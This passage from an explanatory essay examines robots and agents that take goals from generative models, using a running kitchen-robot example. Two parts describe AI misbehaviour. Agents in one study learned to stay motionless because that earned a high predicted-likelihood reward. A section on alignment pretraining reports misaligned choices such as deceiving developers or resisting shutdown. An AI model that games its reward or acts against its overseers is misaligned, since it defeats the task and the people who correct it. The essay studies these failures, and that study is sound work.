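| Full method | 8.01 | 7.56 | 9.81 | 8.46 |

An average of 8.46 is a strong result for a robot with no examples from these users and no definition of tidiness. But the two simple baselines are easy to beat, and the study included no tables set by people, so it doesn't show how close the robot came to a human standard.

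The full method scored lowest on the office scene, where it had to place a keyboard, a mouse and a mug around a fixed tablet. The researchers don't explain the lower score. Perhaps people follow convention when placing a fork but personal habit when placing a mug. However, if people had disagreed more about the office, one would expect its ratings to be more spread out than those for the dining table, and they weren't.

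Filtering made a large difference, especially at the dining table, where the generator's first picture did slightly worse than a straight-line arrangement. Image generators occasionally produce surreal pictures, and the filter removes many of them. It checks whether the picture contains the right objects and whether the robot can build the scene, but not whether the arrangement is good, so its quality still comes from what is typical in the generator's training data.

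Drawing a picture at random and then building it works for dinner tables because people would accept nearly every arrangement the generator is likely to draw. Over many tables, though, this procedure is a form of matching, so with the kitchen figures it would pick a breakage as its goal on one morning in ten.

### Rewards from videos of experts

VIPER, the video method of Escontrela and colleagues, applies the idea to behaviour over time. The researchers freeze the video model once it has learned from recordings of skilled performance, and an agent that knows nothing about the task then learns from the model's scores. Written out, the reward for reaching a new frame $x_{t+1}$ is

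$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

where $k$ sets how far back the model looks. A clumsy movement is improbable in a video of an expert, so it scores badly. In one version of the exploration bonus, several small models predict what will happen next, and the agent earns more where they disagree. Without the bonus the agents' behaviour collapsed, and performance improved as the researchers raised its weight, $\beta$.

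Tests of VIPER covered 28 tasks: 15 with simulated bodies that have to balance or move, 7 Atari games and 6 jobs for a robot arm. They compared it with agents that learned from each task's own reward. VIPER did nearly as well as these agents on the simulated bodies, although they had full information about the state of the simulation and VIPER had only images. It approached their scores on Atari and beat them on the robot arm, where the ordinary reward comes only after a long series of correct actions. It also outperformed an established method that trains a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

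The researchers also trained a video model on two makes of robot arm that had only some tasks in common. The model produced plausible predictions for one arm doing a task that only the other had demonstrated in the training data, and an agent learned the task from the resulting rewards.

These results depend on training videos in which the typical behaviour was good. For the simulated bodies and Atari, Escontrela and colleagues trained agents on the real reward until they stopped improving, recorded 1,000 episodes of each task, and kept the best 50 or 100. For the robot arm, they used 100 demonstrations per task from a motion planner, a program with complete information about the scene. Somebody had therefore written a reward or a planner for every task before VIPER was trained, and the researchers acknowledge that such expert data isn't readily available in the real world.

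The same selection would rescue the kitchen robot. Of 1,000 recorded mornings, about 300 are clean, so if the residents rank them all and keep the best 50, every one of the 50 shows a clean kitchen. Suppose a model trained on these gives 0.98 to clean and, to allow for the unexpected, 0.01 to each of the other outcomes. The careful policy A now has a divergence of 0.15 from the target and the clumsy policy B one of 2.74, whereas B was much the closer of the two with the unselected records. The matching rule and the two policies are the same as before, and the robot now makes the right choice because the residents made a judgement of value when they ranked the mornings. (Methods that learn from records with labels for success rely on the same kind of judgement.)

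Selecting only the best examples can also leave gaps in the training data. In the expert videos of Pong, a simple tennis game, the opponent never scores. When an agent lost a point, the scoreboard showed a score that never appeared in those videos, and the agent's play became erratic. Hiding the scoreboard during training made play steadier. Examples of fifty clean kitchens would likewise not show what to do with a plate that has fallen.

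### Goals and plans from video generators

VIPER's video models were small and trained on a few sets of benchmark tasks. More recent work derives rewards, actions or plans from large generators trained on general video, which covers a far wider range of ordinary life.

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator to make a short video of a task going well, from a written description and a starting image. Its system, GenReward, rewards an agent when its recent behaviour resembles the video and when its actions make it more likely to reach the state shown in a chosen frame. The average return rose from 398 with the benchmark's own reward to 822 with GenReward on a simulated bin-picking task, and from 154 to 814 on a shelf-placing task.

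Two details limit what we can conclude from these figures. The generator had usually received further training on expert videos, although the method also improved on the ordinary reward in a test without that step. More importantly, GenReward adds its rewards to the benchmark's own, so the goal always includes a human definition of success. On a pick-and-place task, even defective generated videos, in which objects jumped from one place to another, raised the return from 454 to 574, and better videos raised it to 796. The videos seem to act largely as a hint that speeds up learning, while the ordinary reward defines success.

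Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generators are Robot Policies*, drop the reward. Their generator predicts a video of the robot carrying out an instruction, and a second network turns the generator's internal signals into movements. The researchers first tuned the generator on videos of people's demonstrations, 50 for each of 24 simulated household tasks, such as moving food from a counter to a sink. The system then succeeded 63% of the time. When they skipped the tuning and trained only the second network, success fell to 9%.

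Training on general video was evidently not enough here, but the reason could be that the generator had not been trained on video of this robot in these kitchens. Such a generator may depict the robot's movements incorrectly even if it has learned how kitchens usually look. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether goals from general video are good.

*Veo-Act* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one of the strongest video generators, Google's Veo 3.1, unmodified. Given a picture of the scene and an instruction to put a named object in a named container, Veo produces a video of a robot doing the task. Another network converts the video into arm and hand positions. When the hand gets close to the object, a conventional robot policy that can react to what it touches takes over. On a mix of scenes designed to confuse that policy and easier versions for comparison, the combined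 system succeeded in 182 of 228 trials (80%), while the policy alone succeeded in 102 (45%). The video alone was useless for the last few centimetres. When the robot followed it all the way through the confusing scenes in simulation, it completed 1 of 90 trials.

The combined system failed in 28 of 90 runs on those same scenes, and the researchers attributed 21 of these failures to the generated video. Veo had invented objects in 8 of these videos and produced or chosen the wrong object in 8, and the robot's hand was badly deformed in 7 (some videos had more than one fault). The other 7 failures happened while the robot was carrying out a sound plan.

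All 21 are errors of generation, in which the generator doesn't produce what the prompt describes. A plate melting into the worktop would be one example. In an error of goal, the generator produces an accurate, believable video of an outcome that people don't want, such as a full sink when the residents want a clean kitchen. Better generators should make errors of generation rarer, but they won't reduce errors of goal, because a video of a full sink accurately shows what most mornings look like.

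*Veo-Act* couldn't have revealed errors in choosing a goal, because a person named the object and the container in every trial and success meant following the instruction. The same is true of most of this recent work. It shows that video generators capture a good deal about how to carry out a task someone has chosen, but it offers much less evidence on whether they can choose the task themselves.

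### How a model can do better than its sources

The agents described so far could at best match the people or programs in their data. An agent can sometimes do better, because different people make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when this happens.

They begin with a proof that plain imitation isn't enough. A model trained on $k$ experts learns the average of their behaviour. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$, the model's score is

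$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

and an average can't exceed its largest member. The improvement comes from sampling at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a generative model favours its more probable outputs, and it works like the weight $\beta$ that moves an agent between matching and likelihood maximising. At temperature 1 the model reproduces the average. Close to zero, it nearly always gives the single most probable output, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

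Suppose a chess position has one good move. Each player in the data finds it 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates these players plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero it plays the good move every time, because that move is four times as likely as any other. If the players still found the good move 40% of the time but all their mistakes were the same tempting capture, the capture would have a probability of 60%, and at a temperature near zero the model would play it every time.

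Zhang and colleagues trained models on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions in which the lower temperature removed a serious blunder.

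The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the players it learned from. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1000 behaves like a stronger player who makes scattered errors, whereas players rated 1500 share more of their weaknesses. Consistent with this, they found less variety in the stronger group's moves, although they could measure variety only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames.

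The kitchen example includes both kinds of mistake. Breakages differ between households, since one drops a glass and another chips a bowl, but most households leave the dishes for the same reason. Setting $\beta$ to 0.2 therefore nearly eliminated breakages but left dishes in the sink almost every morning. If the figures for clean mornings and dishes were swapped, so that households had a clean kitchen on 60% of mornings, the same setting would produce one on 97%. Averaging therefore improves on the records when people usually get something right, but makes matters worse when most of them make the same mistake.

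Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, confirmed the effect with facts instead of moves. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, then generated paragraphs from simulated experts who were each right about some facts and wrong about others. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a language model trained on their paragraphs answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The experts' errors were independent, so about 20 experts gave the same right answer to a question while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

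Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote isn't always reliable. They describe a second way for a model to do better, which depends on who speaks. Lawyers write about law more often than other people do, so text about law contains more expert opinion than a random sample of the population would. Suppose an expert is right about a topic 90% of the time and a novice 10%. If both write equally often, half of what they write is true. If the expert instead writes 90% of the text and the novice 10%, the share of true statements is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. In experiments with simulated experts, the trained models were highly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects, even though each expert knew only a small part of the whole.

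### The conditions behind the successes

The experiments suggest three conditions under which typical outcomes are a good guide to wanted ones.

**The people in the records could control the outcome.** Someone laying a table can move a fork in a second, so its position is good evidence of where they want it. Washing up after a dinner party takes far more effort, so a full sink is weak evidence of what the residents would choose if it took none. Using a robot makes this condition harder to meet in one respect, because the robot can often easily do what the people in its data found too tiring or too expensive.

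**They wanted what the present user wants.** Kapelyukh and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment. Ten people, some left-handed, arranged a plate and cutlery as they would like it for their own dinner. The researchers then hid one object at a time and had the image generator fill the gap. Its median error was about 5 cm for the fork and between 1 and 2.2 cm for the other three objects, whereas random placement missed the fork by 26 cm. The generator was given the rest of each person's arrangement, which was apparently enough information about what that person wanted. VIPER and *Veo-Act* dealt with the problem more simply, by specifying the task.

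**The records over-represent what went well.** Escontrela and colleagues ensured this by discarding at least 90% of their episodes. Photographs of dinner tables probably meet the condition without filtering, since people seldom photograph a badly set table. The condition can be relaxed when mistakes are scattered enough for a vote to remove many of them, as they were in the chess games, which nobody selected for quality.

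The strength of selection needed depends on how common the wanted outcome already is. In the kitchen records, dishes are twice as common as a clean kitchen, so a clean kitchen becomes the most common outcome if people are more than twice as likely to record one. If they are three times as likely, the proportions become about 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, and with $\beta = 0.2$ the robot cleans on 88% of mornings. Photographs that proud owners post online might well be biased to that degree. Footage from cameras that film every kitchen every morning would not be, so a model trained on it would predict the state of kitchens more accurately but would be a worse source of goals.

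## How common but bad outcomes enter the target and grow there

Records that over-represent what went well make a generative model a better source of goals, but records can also over-represent what went badly. An outcome's share can change between what happens and what people record, and again between those records and what a model trained on them generates. The robot's target has the same proportions as the model's output.

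Let $a(x)$ be the share of occasions on which outcome $x$ actually happens, and $w(x)$ the average number of times one such occasion appears in the training data, counting copies. The share of the data that shows $x$ is then

$$d(x) \propto a(x)\,w(x)$$

A model that has learned its data perfectly and runs at temperature $T$ produces $x$ with probability

$$m(x) \propto d(x)^{1/T}$$

As in the chess experiments, a low temperature exaggerates whatever is most common in the data.

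Newsworthiness raises $w$ for unusual events. People tell friends when they break a favourite bowl, but hardly anyone reports another morning of unwashed plates. Many unusual events are accidents or crimes, so this tends to make the records look worse than life. Advertising usually has the opposite effect, because sellers show their products at their best. Repetition favours whatever people copy, good or bad. Unless a developer removes duplicates, a sentence on a thousand web pages counts a thousand times. Post-training can push either way, depending on what the raters reward, and it can also make a model's output much less varied.

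Suppose the kitchen figures describe what really happens in homes. The table shows how often the same outcomes would appear in messages between friends and in advertisements. Friends are ten times as likely to mention a morning with a breakage as any other morning, and advertisements are twenty times as likely to show a clean kitchen as any other kitchen. Both factors are invented.

| | Clean | Dishes | Broken |
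|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Recorded in messages | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Produced from messages, $T = 0.2$ | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Recorded in advertisements | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Produced from advertisements, $T = 0.2$ | over 0.99 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

With the messages, the rarest outcome in homes becomes the robot's goal on 93% of mornings, even though the model learned its data correctly. The advertisements suit these residents only because sellers and residents both like clean kitchens.

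Some households also leave far more records than others. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of a kitchen without naming a place. In an automated comparison, 96% of the pictures were closer to those it made of North American kitchens than to those it made of Asian or African ones, although most of the world's kitchens are outside North America.

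### Falsehoods that a model copies correctly

A model can produce bad content because it has learned its data well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two causes of false answers. Some occur because the model has not learned a task well enough. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123. The correct answer is 152,643. Other false answers have a high likelihood under the training data, so training encourages them. The paper calls these imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

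The mirror doesn't fit the formula for $d(x)$, because people also write about things that never happened. A fuller version needs a second term:

$$d(x) \propto a(x)\,w(x) + i(x)$$

Here $i(x)$ stands for invention, including fiction, rumour and honest error. The seven years of bad luck come entirely from $i(x)$. Text that contradicts the superstition is probably scarce, because few people write about breaking a mirror and then having seven ordinary years.

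The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. In Lin and colleagues' main comparison, the best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but no misconception behind them, which suggests that the misconceptions, not the wording, caused the decline.

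These percentages don't measure how often the models made false statements in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 and used what they learned to write another 380. They also ran the models at temperature zero, which favours a widespread misconception over answers that are individually less common.

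Much less is known about current models. In the benchmark's updated version, models choose between one correct and one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that contemporary models approach the human score on this version. But it also reports that a simple classifier can separate correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy without using the question, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier uses six features of the answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations, and most of its accuracy comes from the negations. The questions are about popular misconceptions, so a negative answer is often appropriate, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. A model could still earn much of its score by preferring cautious-sounding answers. Choosing a true answer over a false one is also easier than writing a true answer without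 being shown the options, so these scores don't show how often current models produce imitative falsehoods when they write freely.

One question in the benchmark asks which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering language models, reports that models often answer "Gillette" and suggests that advertising slogans in the training data are the likely reason. None of these papers tests that explanation on the razor question, but it is plausible because Gillette paid to have its slogan repeated, and nobody pays to spread the answer that there is no best razor.

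### A failure foreseen and carried out

A controller can also predict a bad outcome correctly and then bring it about. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot controller that predicts a short stretch of video and the matching movements. The robot carries out some of the movements, looks again and makes a new prediction, so the researchers could compare the controller's predictions with what happened.

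They tested it on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking blocks, after training it on 50 successful demonstrations of each. It succeeded in 87% of trials in clean scenes like those in the demonstrations. When the researchers changed the backgrounds, lighting and table height and added clutter, success fell to 48%.

They then examined 20 randomly chosen failures from each setting. In 19 of the 20 failures in clean scenes, the robot did what the predicted video showed, including the bad result. It never released a block, stacked blocks in the wrong order, or dropped an object beside its target. In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misreading the scene, for example by mistaking a distracting object for the target.

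The training objective explains how a correct prediction can accompany a bad action. Write $s$ for the scene and the instruction, $u$ for the movements and $v$ for the video. The probability of movements and video together is

$$p(v, u \mid s) = p(u \mid s)\; p(v \mid s, u)$$

The factor $p(u \mid s)$ is the probability of the movements in this situation, and $p(v \mid s, u)$ is the probability of what the camera will see if the robot makes them. Training fits both to recordings. If the controller generates movements that will put the blocks in the wrong order, the most accurate video shows them in the wrong order. Predicting that failure accurately satisfies the training objective as well as predicting a success accurately would. The instruction makes suitable movements more likely, but nothing checks the predicted result against the instruction before the robot moves.

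Another experiment by Sidorov and colleagues supports this reading. Extra training on video prediction raised success in the altered scenes by 8.0%, but made no significant difference in the clean ones. It helped in the altered scenes because poor predictions were causing failures there. In the clean scenes, the predictions were already good, and the failures came from the controller choosing the wrong movements.

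The review covers only 40 failures, all in simulation. Each prediction covers only a short time ahead, so some failures may have become visible when it was nearly too late to prevent them. The demonstrations were successful, so the controller wasn't copying common failures from its data. The kitchen robot has less protection than this controller because its target includes breakages.

### From 56% to 99%

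Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion greatly exaggerated real demographic imbalances. They generated 100 images for each occupation using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation. They classed 99% of the software developers in the images as white, while 56% of software developers in 2021 US labour statistics identified as white.

The odds of a white developer rise from $0.56/0.44 = 1.27$ in the labour statistics to $0.99/0.01 = 99$ in the model's output. If the training data matched the labour statistics and low-temperature sampling alone caused the rise, $1/T$ would have to be about 19. If recording alone caused it, each white developer would have to appear in the data about 78 times as often as each of the others. Together, much smaller effects could produce the same rise. If 80% of the developers in the training pictures were white, a $1/T$ of 3.3 would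 be enough.

Exaggerating the majority can't be the whole explanation, however. In the same statistics, cooks are more often white than chefs are. Raising both sets of odds to the same power would preserve that order, yet most of the generated cooks were shown as non-white and most of the chefs as white. Bianchi and colleagues connect this reversal with prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much. The pictures seem to reflect an idea of who holds which job, which could have entered through the choice of whom to photograph or through the captions.

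The weak point of the measurement is that a model, CLIP, classified the faces. CLIP represents images and text as vectors that a computer can compare, and Stable Diffusion also uses it to interpret prompts. The researchers took photographs of people who had identified themselves as white, Black or Asian and averaged CLIP's vectors for each group. They then assigned every generated face to the group with the nearest average, even if another was almost as close. If CLIP places polished portraits closer to the white average for some reason unrelated to race, the 99% is too high. Bianchi and colleagues say that they measure how the model represents the images and not anyone's true race, which a generated face doesn't have. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but a classification error would have to be very large to account for a gap of 43 percentage points, and the researchers also inspected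 the images of developers themselves and found almost exclusively pale faces.

### How much of the amplification comes from the prompt

Labour statistics can't show whether the model exaggerates its data or the data were already lopsided. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training images instead. They studied gender in 62 occupations, with four prompts and 500 images per prompt for each occupation. If women make up $G$ per cent of the generated images and $T_f$ per cent of the training images, they define amplification as

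$$|G - 50| - |T_f - 50|$$

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the gap from an even split grew by $40 - 25 = 15$ percentage points. The average increase over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, but it depended heavily on which training images were used for the comparison.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
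| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The reason is that people tend to mention what is unusual. Captions stated the mechanic's gender in 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, but in only 30% of those of male mechanics. Suppose that women make up 25% of all the mechanics pictured. Among captions that don't mention gender, their share is

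$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.32}{0.25 \times 0.32 + 0.75 \times 0.70} \approx 13\%$$

A prompt with only the word "mechanic" resembles these captions, so a model that reproduced its data faithfully would draw women about 13% of the time.

Newsworthiness can therefore make a remarkable event overrepresented in the whole collection, perhaps greatly, but underrepresented in the part that a plain prompt selects. People who record such an event usually mention what was remarkable about it. The word "kitchen" alone would then mostly select pictures in which nobody had noted anything unusual.

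Seshadri and colleagues make a strong case that the model adds less bias than it first appears to, although they used CLIP to classify the images, and some amplification remained with two of the four prompts even after the closest matching. Their result doesn't explain the 99%, because it concerns gender and takes the training data as its standard. A model could match its data exactly and still be far from the labour statistics. Where the bias comes from matters to a developer deciding whether to rewrite captions or change how the model generates images, but a robot that takes its goals from plain prompts gets the lopsided proportions either way.

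Both studies used early versions of Stable Diffusion. Developers can correct a distortion once they know about it. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E drew people in various occupations with a range of skin tones, which they attribute to safeguards OpenAI had added. But DALL-E still produced other stereotypes. Given the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", for example, it drew a visibly disabled woman listening to somebody else.

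Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, audited five image models, including the newer GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro. They generated 8,000 pictures of objects such as cars, laptops and sofas. Some prompts named only the object, and others added a group of people, as in "car for women". The pictures from the plain prompts were most similar to those for middle-aged people and white people, and least similar to those for elderly people and women. In 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, all 20 pictures matched on at least one attribute. For instance, laptops for women were rose gold. If 80% of the pictures a model generates share a colour, the chance that 20 in a row have it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, so batches this uniform suggest very narrow distributions.

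The audit doesn't cover people at work, so it can't show whether the software developer figure has changed. It also has no data on which cars or laptops people prefer, so it can't measure amplification relative to real life. But it shows that newer models can still turn a tendency into a consistent pattern in their output. Prompts meant to reduce the bias made the groups' pictures more alike, but also less varied within each group.

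### Why samples are poor evidence of base rates

Estimating a base rate by asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers can fail badly after post-training. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose among the numbers 1 to 5 with equal probability, in separate calls at temperature 1, and it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

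The model responded only to the largest part of the target. When the instructions called for option A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B. A higher temperature won't fix this, because on some tasks the gap between the two leading options was more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about $14/\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 17$, and GPT-4o's maximum is 2.

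Instruction tuning appears to cause much of the problem. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A model that always answered "dishes" would have an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0.40 + 0.10) = 0.40$ on the kitchen figures. In three families of smaller models, the average error was about 0.20 before instruction tuning and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on other text left the error almost unchanged in the one family where they could check. The untuned models weren't reliable samplers either, since all three failed on both uneven five-option targets.

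The same models describe a distribution much better than they sample from it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities in a single answer, the average error on five tasks was only 0.03, though this is easy when the task states the distribution. In a harder test, the model had to estimate the public's answers to 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Adding up the replies of 100 simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46, while asking directly for the percentages gave 0.22.

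Two hundred identical answers from a post-trained model are therefore weak evidence about a base rate. If the model describes a kitchen full of dishes every time, that is probably its most favoured answer, but the share of such kitchens in its training data could be 50% or 95%. Asking again adds little because every call has the same bias. Asking for percentages works better, but at best it gives an estimate of what the records contain, including the distortions of recording.

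Reading the model's internal probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because they have collapsed too. Suppose post-training puts both a clean kitchen and a breakage 14 nats below dishes in log-probability. A likelihood-maximising robot again chooses between the careful policy A (clean 0.90, dishes 0.10) and the clumsy policy B (clean 0.20, dishes 0.60, broken 0.20). A's average penalty is $0.9 \times 14 = 12.6$ nats and B's is $0.4 \times 14 = 5.6$. The original penalties were 0.62 and 0.50, so the robot now prefers B by a far wider margin.

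### Predictions about AI systems themselves

When a developer gives a language model the role of an AI assistant, the model draws on text about how AI systems behave. Much of that text is fiction or warnings, and people wrote a lot of it before capable systems existed. It entered the data through $i(x)$ in the formula above. Researchers worry that training on such stories could make a model behave like the AI systems in them, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

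Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and differed mainly in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most documents about AI, about 9% of the text, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
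- The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. One model's documents showed AI systems choosing misaligned actions, and the other's showed them choosing aligned ones.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over.

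| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad stories make a model worse is mixed. Adding them had no effect on the held-back questions, but it raised the rate of bad answers on the covered ones by six percentage points, to about the level expected from choosing randomly between two options. Removing the AI documents had a clearer effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable ones, so the result doesn't show that stories of misbehaviour were the cause.

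Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The model trained with aligned examples chose misaligned actions far less often than the filtered model, even though its training data still included all the ordinary text about dangerous AI. Many of the added documents described an AI system that considered the misaligned action and rejected it, so they showed what to do in situations that the filtered model's training data rarely covered. Developers therefore have some control over the prediction, because they can add examples of the behaviour they want before it becomes common.

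Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with aligned examples. After post-training, the model with misaligned examples also did better than the unfiltered one, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. Adding aligned examples only in the last 1% of the initial training also worked well, with 15% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13% when the examples were included throughout. These improvements came with a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on general ability tests.

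Choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many steps with real tools, and the post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. Each version took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers couldn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the fall from 45% to 9%, which also appears on the held-back questions, but it could explain the rise from 45% to 51%, which doesn't appear on them.

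## Why predictions favour things staying as they are

Most things stay the same from one moment to the next, so "no change" is usually a good forecast. An agent that takes a generative model's forecast as its goal therefore has a reason to leave things as they are, whether or not anybody likes them that way. This can happen even if the model learned from accurate records in which every task ends well.

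### A good forecast that makes a poor goal

Suppose a certain law stays unchanged in any given year with probability 0.9, and the years are independent. A forecaster who predicts "no change" every January is right nine years out of ten. Over ten years,

$$P(\text{no change}) = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35, \qquad P(\text{one change, in year 4}) = 0.9^{9} \times 0.1 \approx 0.039$$

The path with no change is the most probable one, nine times as likely as any path with a single change in a particular year. But there is a 65% chance of at least one change, so, as with the weighted coin, the most probable path usually doesn't happen.

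A forecaster can handle this by not treating the most likely path as a prediction about the decade. An agent that maximises likelihood would never change the law, while one that matches the distribution would change it in about one year out of ten, whether the law was good or bad. The law stays the same in some years because people are content with it, in others because they dislike it but can't agree on a replacement, and in others because nobody thinks about it. The 0.9 probability of no change in a given year covers all three cases, although only contentment is a reason to keep the law.

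How strongly predictions favour no change also depends on how finely the model divides time. The kitchen figures (clean 0.30, dishes 0.60, broken 0.10) describe only the morning, but a video model predicts the whole night step by step. Suppose there are dishes in the sink at midnight. Before eight o'clock somebody may wash up or break something, and after that nothing changes. For the dishes to last the night with probability 0.60, they must last each hour with probability $0.6^{1/8} \approx 0.938$. In the first hour, washing up accounts for 0.046 of the remaining 0.062.

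| Length of one step | Dishes stay for one step | Dishes stay all night | Likeliest single path to a clean kitchen | Odds of dishes against that path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 to 1 |
| One hour | 0.938 | 0.60 | 0.046 | 13 to 1 |
| Four minutes | 0.9958 | 0.60 | 0.0032 | 188 to 1 |
| One minute | 0.9989 | 0.60 | 0.0008 | 752 to 1 |

The total chance of a clean kitchen is 0.30 in every row. Shorter steps divide that chance among more paths, which differ only in when somebody washes up, while the outcome in which nobody washes up remains a single path. A robot that maximises the likelihood of the video compares single paths, so at one-minute steps it overwhelmingly favours leaving the dishes.

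Matching removes this effect only for a robot that washes up at random times. If the robot always washes up in the first minute, its divergence from the target is $\ln(1/0.0008) \approx 7.1$ nats, compared with 0.51 for never washing up. If it washes up every night but varies the time as the people in the records do, the divergence is 1.20, the same as when the model covers only the morning.

### Robots that hardly moved

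Escontrela and colleagues had this problem with their simulated robot arm. When they trained the video model at the full frame rate, it assigned high likelihood to stationary trajectories, and the agents that learned from its scores rarely moved or touched anything. The training videos all showed a planning program carrying out the task, so they did not cause the problem.

The researchers suggest that the arm's controller works in very short steps and that the arm accelerates slowly at the start of each demonstration, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. Using only every fourth frame, both in training and when scoring the agent, helped. An arm at work moves visibly over four frames, which makes standing still a worse prediction. In the kitchen table, lengthening the steps from one minute to four likewise cuts the odds against cleaning from 752 to 188. Escontrela and colleagues give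 no figures for the size of the improvement.

In one comparison, the researchers replaced the video model with a network that predicts a compressed description of the coming frames, and rewarded the agent when the prediction was close. The agents often settled into a stationary pose, which again earned a high reward. A motionless scene is easy to predict, so this is close to the dark room that critics of active inference describe. Escontrela and colleagues also expect stationary behaviour on many tasks if the model scores each frame without using the earlier ones, because an agent could then find one high-scoring pose and hold it.

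A model that generates still images can also reproduce the current arrangement in the goal image. The table-arranging robot of Kapelyukh and colleagues gives its image generator parts of a photograph of the untidy table, such as the table's edges, and the generator fills in the rest. If the objects' shadows remained visible, the generator often drew the objects in their original positions to match the shadows. The researchers solved this by erasing a wider area around each object.

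The generator's inference was sensible, because a fork-shaped shadow is strong evidence of a fork. But the robot needed a picture of the table after tidying, and the photograph showed it before. Any information about the present scene can bias the prediction towards the current arrangement in this way. Designers can't remove all of it, because some is necessary. This robot, for example, needed the edges of the table to avoid placing a plate over empty space.

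### What language models advise

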